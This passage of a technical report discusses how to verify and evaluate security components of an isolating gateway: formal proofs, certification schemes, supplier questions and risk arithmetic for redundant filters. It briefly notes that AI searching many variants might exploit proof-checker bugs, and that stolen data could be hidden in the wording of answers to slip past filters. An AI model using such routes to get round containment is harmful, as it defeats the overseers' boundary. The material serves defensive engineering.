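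Finally, the checker may have a bug. A human author is unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an AI system that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle limit this risk with a small core. Verus relies on the solver Z3, a much larger program, so a result in Verus requires more trust than an seL4 proof in Isabelle. For an important component, running a second checker written by different people is worth the effort.

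### Faster attacks on the code left over

AI also makes it easier to attack whatever remains unproved. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), which draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts, warns that AI is shortening the time attackers need, though defenders can use the same systems. It proposes that practitioners meet in cycles of four to six weeks to examine the new tools and write guidance for infrastructure operators.

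Attackers would use such systems to look for flaws in the gateway filter's network driver and boot code. Proving only the filter's central check and leaving everything around it to ordinary testing is therefore riskier than it was when finding such flaws took a skilled person months.

Cheaper proofs would let the gateway's designers extend verification to much of this code. The filter is small, its format is simple, and the designers control its source code. They can do less for accelerators, because the manufacturers control the firmware and an operator can't verify code it can't see. AI tools can still search compiled firmware for flaws, so attackers may benefit from them before the operator does.

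## How can an operator judge a claim that a component is verified?

An operator who buys a guard or a kernel usually can't repeat the developer's proofs and often can't see the source code. Governments had the same problem when they began buying secure computers, so since the 1980s they have had outside evaluators examine and rate products. The ratings are useful, but neither of the two main public schemes, the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, requires a proof about the program's code at any level.

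### From A1 to EAL7

The Orange Book is the common name for the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. In it, the US Department of Defense (1985) set out ratings from D, for systems that failed to earn anything better, up to A1, "Verified Design". For an A1 rating, a developer had to do the following, among much else:

- Write a formal model of the security policy and prove that it is consistent with its axioms.
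- Write a formal specification of what the trusted computing base does, including its error messages.
- Show that the specification agrees with the model, using a mixture of formal and informal arguments.
- Compare the specification with the source code, by hand or otherwise.
- Use formal methods in the search for covert channels.

The fourth step was the weakest. Even with a flawless model, specification and proof, the gatehouse programmer could have sent a whole 64-byte block instead of a short reply. Only a careful reader of the code or a tester would have found the extra bytes. The Orange Book therefore also required a team to analyze and attack the design, source code and object code. A system could earn the rating only if the team found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable mistakes in the code.

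In 1985, the Department of Defense expected later systems to have proofs down to the source code "where feasible", but considered most improvements beyond A1 out of reach at the time. The seL4 team completed a source-code proof for a general-purpose kernel 24 years later.

An A1 rating also covered only the product, independent of any particular site, and didn't authorize anyone to use it. Officials still had to examine each installation and take responsibility for it.

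The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, have seven levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). The standard is still being revised, and a new edition of the part that defines the levels, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in April 2026.

According to the seL4 project's guide to certification, developers need formal methods only from EAL6 upward. At EAL6 they must supply a formal model of the security policy. They can describe the design in a semi-formal notation, which has fixed rules but doesn't support a full proof. At EAL7 the functional specification and the design must be formal too, with a formal correspondence between each level of description and the next. At both EAL6 and EAL7, an informal mapping is enough to connect the design to the code.

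seL4's proofs go further than this, since they reach the C code and, in some configurations, the binary. They still don't give anyone a certificate, because they mostly concern one of the scheme's six assurance classes, the one for product development. The other five include testing, vulnerability assessment and life-cycle support. Suppose a company builds a guard on seL4 and keeps the master copy on an office computer that any employee can alter. The kernel's theorems would still be true, but the evaluators would be right to refuse a certificate.

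A certificate doesn't imply a proof. *Common Criteria Certificates*, a list from the testing company atsec, includes L4Re, a separation kernel that received EAL4+ in April 2026. EAL4 doesn't require formal methods. The plus sign means that the certification included additional requirements, which a buyer has to look up.

### The withdrawn profile for separation kernels

A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The NSA used the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), written by its Information Assurance Directorate, for separation kernels. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues call it the first US government-approved profile for high-robustness products in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010). Green Hills Software says its INTEGRITY-178 is the only operating system certified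 under the profile, and the only one certified at EAL6 or higher.

The NSA withdrew the Separation Kernel Protection Profile in 2011. The agency's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* lists problems with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. In Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), a spokesman for SYSGO, a competitor of Green Hills, gives two reasons. He says that security at high assurance levels depends heavily on where a system runs, which evaluators of a kernel can't take into account, and that somebody has to maintain a certificate after the product has met the requirements.

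These are good reasons to evaluate more than the kernel, but they aren't objections to separation kernels or proofs. The NSA still called separation kernels a sound design choice. It stopped supporting certificates for operating systems on their own and asked for an assurance argument that covers the whole system in its context.

The two companies still disagreed about the old certificates in 2020. SYSGO's spokesman said that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained them for nine years, so the certified versions would still contain any flaw discovered since. Green Hills' marketing director called this "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said Green Hills gives customers updated versions with new evidence to the same standard, and that the public database of known vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

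SYSGO is right about what the certificate covers. Green Hills' newer evidence may be just as good, but then a buyer should examine that evidence instead of relying on a certificate for an older version. The empty vulnerability record is weaker support, because few outside researchers can study a proprietary kernel. (In 2019, the countries that recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates set a five-year limit on them.)

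### Raise the Bar

Cross-domain solutions for US government use have their own rules, called Raise the Bar. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the rules cover the design, development, assessment and use of every solution that protects classified US government information or is sold for export. The NSA first published them in 2018, according to Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178 Standards Raise the Bar*.

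Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, gives the Defense Department's account of how these products are tested and approved. The NSA updates the requirements every year. A laboratory tests every feature of a new product, including those the customer doesn't plan to use, and later tests any changes or repairs. The equipment is tested again where it will run, and officials renew their approval every year. Adam warns that building a new solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so most agencies should buy or modify an existing one.

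The detailed requirements are on restricted government networks, so an outsider can't tell whether they call for proofs. The published process consists of tests and inspections. It addresses both problems that SYSGO's spokesman described, because evaluators examine the installed system and return after every change.

The rules have also influenced how companies build guards. Cliche, Brock and colleagues report in *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* that designers now prefer to filter in hardware because Raise the Bar recognizes hardware as part of a robust design. Separation kernels are still in use. Green Hills reports that a Collins Aerospace product on the NSA's approved list runs on a newer version of INTEGRITY-178.

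An AI company that buys an approved guard benefits from this testing, but its gateway will have different rules, connected systems and updates from the system the laboratory examined.

### Seven questions for the supplier

An operator can turn Potts and colleagues' demand for precise claims into a list of questions. Their order matters because each answer narrows the claim the next question is about.

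1. Which property did the developers prove? The evidence is the theorem itself, with an explanation that an engineer can compare with the security policy. "No buffer overflows" and "only legal answers leave" are both worth proving, but only the second describes what a filter is for. The wording needs attention as well. Cliche and colleagues call their hardware message checker "formally verifiable", which means that somebody could prove it correct. Their speed tests used only valid messages, so those tests provide no evidence that the checker rejects bad ones.

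2. Which code does the proof cover? The supplier should provide a list of functions with checked proofs, generated by the build to avoid errors like those in libcrux's status file, alongside a list of everything else in the product.

3. In which configuration? The evidence is an exact match between the delivered system and a configuration the developers have proved, including the processor, the number of cores and the build options. How the buyer arranges the programs matters too. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies between the partitions of its scheduler, not between any two programs. If an engineer puts the filter and the network software in the same partition, the theorem doesn't keep the filter's data secret from the network software.

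4. Under which assumptions? The proof tool can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the developers should add what they assume about the hardware, the compiler and the people who run the system. Each assumption then needs a test or a person responsible for it. Besides testing its assumptions, the seL4 project tests verified code to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

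5. Who checked it? The best evidence is that the buyer or an independent laboratory has rerun the proofs, and that somebody outside the development team has read the specification. Evaluators also need to trust the proof tool. For A1, the National Computer Security Center, or NCSC, ran a separate process to endorse verification tools. Aviation has a similar standard, and in the seL4 project's view Isabelle should be able to meet it, but the project knows of no case in which Isabelle has been qualified.

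6. Is the deployed binary the verified one? Potts and colleagues recommend that critical systems have guarantees down to the binary. Without such a proof, the buyer can build the program from the verified source, compare its hash with the delivered copy and use attestation to check what the machine starts. This still leaves the compiler to be trusted. A1 had a requirement for this problem too, called trusted distribution, under which sites had to check that each update exactly matched the master copy.

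7. What happens at the next update? The supplier should show the results of an automatic proof run for each release and name any theorem that no longer holds. The buyer needs a rule for urgent repairs, because attackers may exploit a known flaw before anyone has repaired the proof. One sensible rule is to install the update, treat the changed code as tested instead of proved, and set a date for the new proof. Potts and colleagues recommend reviving the Orange Book's Rating Maintenance Phase, in which evaluators concentrated on each change and its effect on the whole system.

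### The questions applied to the gateway

Suppose the designers of the example gateway choose a verified configuration of seL4 for the filter's computer, generate the parser with EverParse, and give the drives and the key server a cryptographic library with some verified functions. The table marks each part by the evidence that it does its main job.

| Part | Mark | What the evidence covers | What could still go wrong |
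|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Proved | The code follows its specification and keeps partitions apart, on one core and without DMA | A fault in cache handling, boot code or the processor |
| Parser | Proved | Every read stays inside the message, and the parser accepts only the described format | A bug in Z3, the compiler or the unproved network driver |
| Cryptography | Tested | Some functions have checked proofs, and tests cover the code that calls them | The calling code repeats a nonce |
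| Device attestation | Assumed | Researchers proved a model of the repaired SPDM handshake secure | The accelerator's firmware doesn't follow the model, or an attacker has a signing key |
| Configuration | Tested | A verified program sets up the access rights as described, and engineers try the forbidden paths | The description grants access that nobody intended |

Cryptography gets the lower mark because correct ciphers aren't enough to keep messages secret. The designers could raise that mark by proving that the message counter never repeats. They can't do the same for attestation, since the manufacturer controls the firmware and the signing keys. Until the manufacturer supplies better evidence, the designers have to assume that attestation works and protect the hardware physically.

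Configuration is likely to stay at "tested", because a person still has to decide whether the policy is the right one.

Good assessments of the individual components also don't prove that the gateway as a whole is secure. According to Potts and colleagues, a complete argument requires the designers to prove that the system starts with the intended components and access rights, that the trusted components behave as required, and that the remaining components can't violate the policy whatever they do. The last proof lets the designers leave the inference software out of the trusted computing base.

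### How much does one more proof help?

Suppose each of the five parts has a 5% chance per year of an exploitable flaw, the flaws are independent, and any one of them breaks the boundary. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody has measured such rates for a gateway. The boundary survives the year only if all five parts do, so the risk is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

If a system has five parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%. A complete proof that makes the kernel perfect, with the other parts unchanged, lowers that risk to 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%, a reduction of only about four percentage points. Even if four parts were perfect, the fifth would still leave a 5% risk.

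In practice, the parts won't be equally risky. If configuration has a 20% chance of a flaw and each of the other parts 1%, the total risk is 23.2%. Making the kernel perfect lowers this to 22.4%, while halving the risk from configuration lowers it to 13.5%. An operator should therefore work on the weakest part first, even if careful review and testing can't make it perfect.

A second boundary can help much more. If an attacker must break two independent boundaries that each have a 5% chance of failing, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Even two of the original gateways, each with a 22.6% risk, would together have a risk of 5.1%, about the same as one gateway with four perfect parts.

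This result holds only if the gateways fail independently, which is doubtful. Two gateways of the same design have the same bugs, so an attacker who has broken one can break the other in the same way. Using different suppliers helps, but the products may still share a processor, a compiler or an open-source library, or follow the same faulty standard. For example, two teams that correctly implemented the original WPA2 standard would both have reinstalled the key. An administrator with access to both gateways could open both, as could anyone who stole their password.

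A small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose each boundary still has a 5% risk, but this now includes a 1% chance of a common flaw that breaks both. The remaining risk for each boundary is then about 4%, and the chance that both fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² ≈ 1.2%

This is nearly five times the 0.25% for independent boundaries, and most of it comes from the common flaw. Improving either boundary separately would hardly reduce it.

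A NIST control for cross-domain systems, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AC-4(27) Information Flow Enforcement*, calls for redundant, independent filters for each type of data. Owl Cyber Defense's vendor guide, *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, similarly advises implementing each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one compromised component or piece of code doesn't defeat the others.

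For the gateway, this could mean placing a second filter after the first, with a different processor and kernel, separate administrators, and a parser written by people who haven't seen the first filter's parser. The text format is simple enough to make a second filter affordable. But neither filter would catch stolen data hidden in the wording of an answer.
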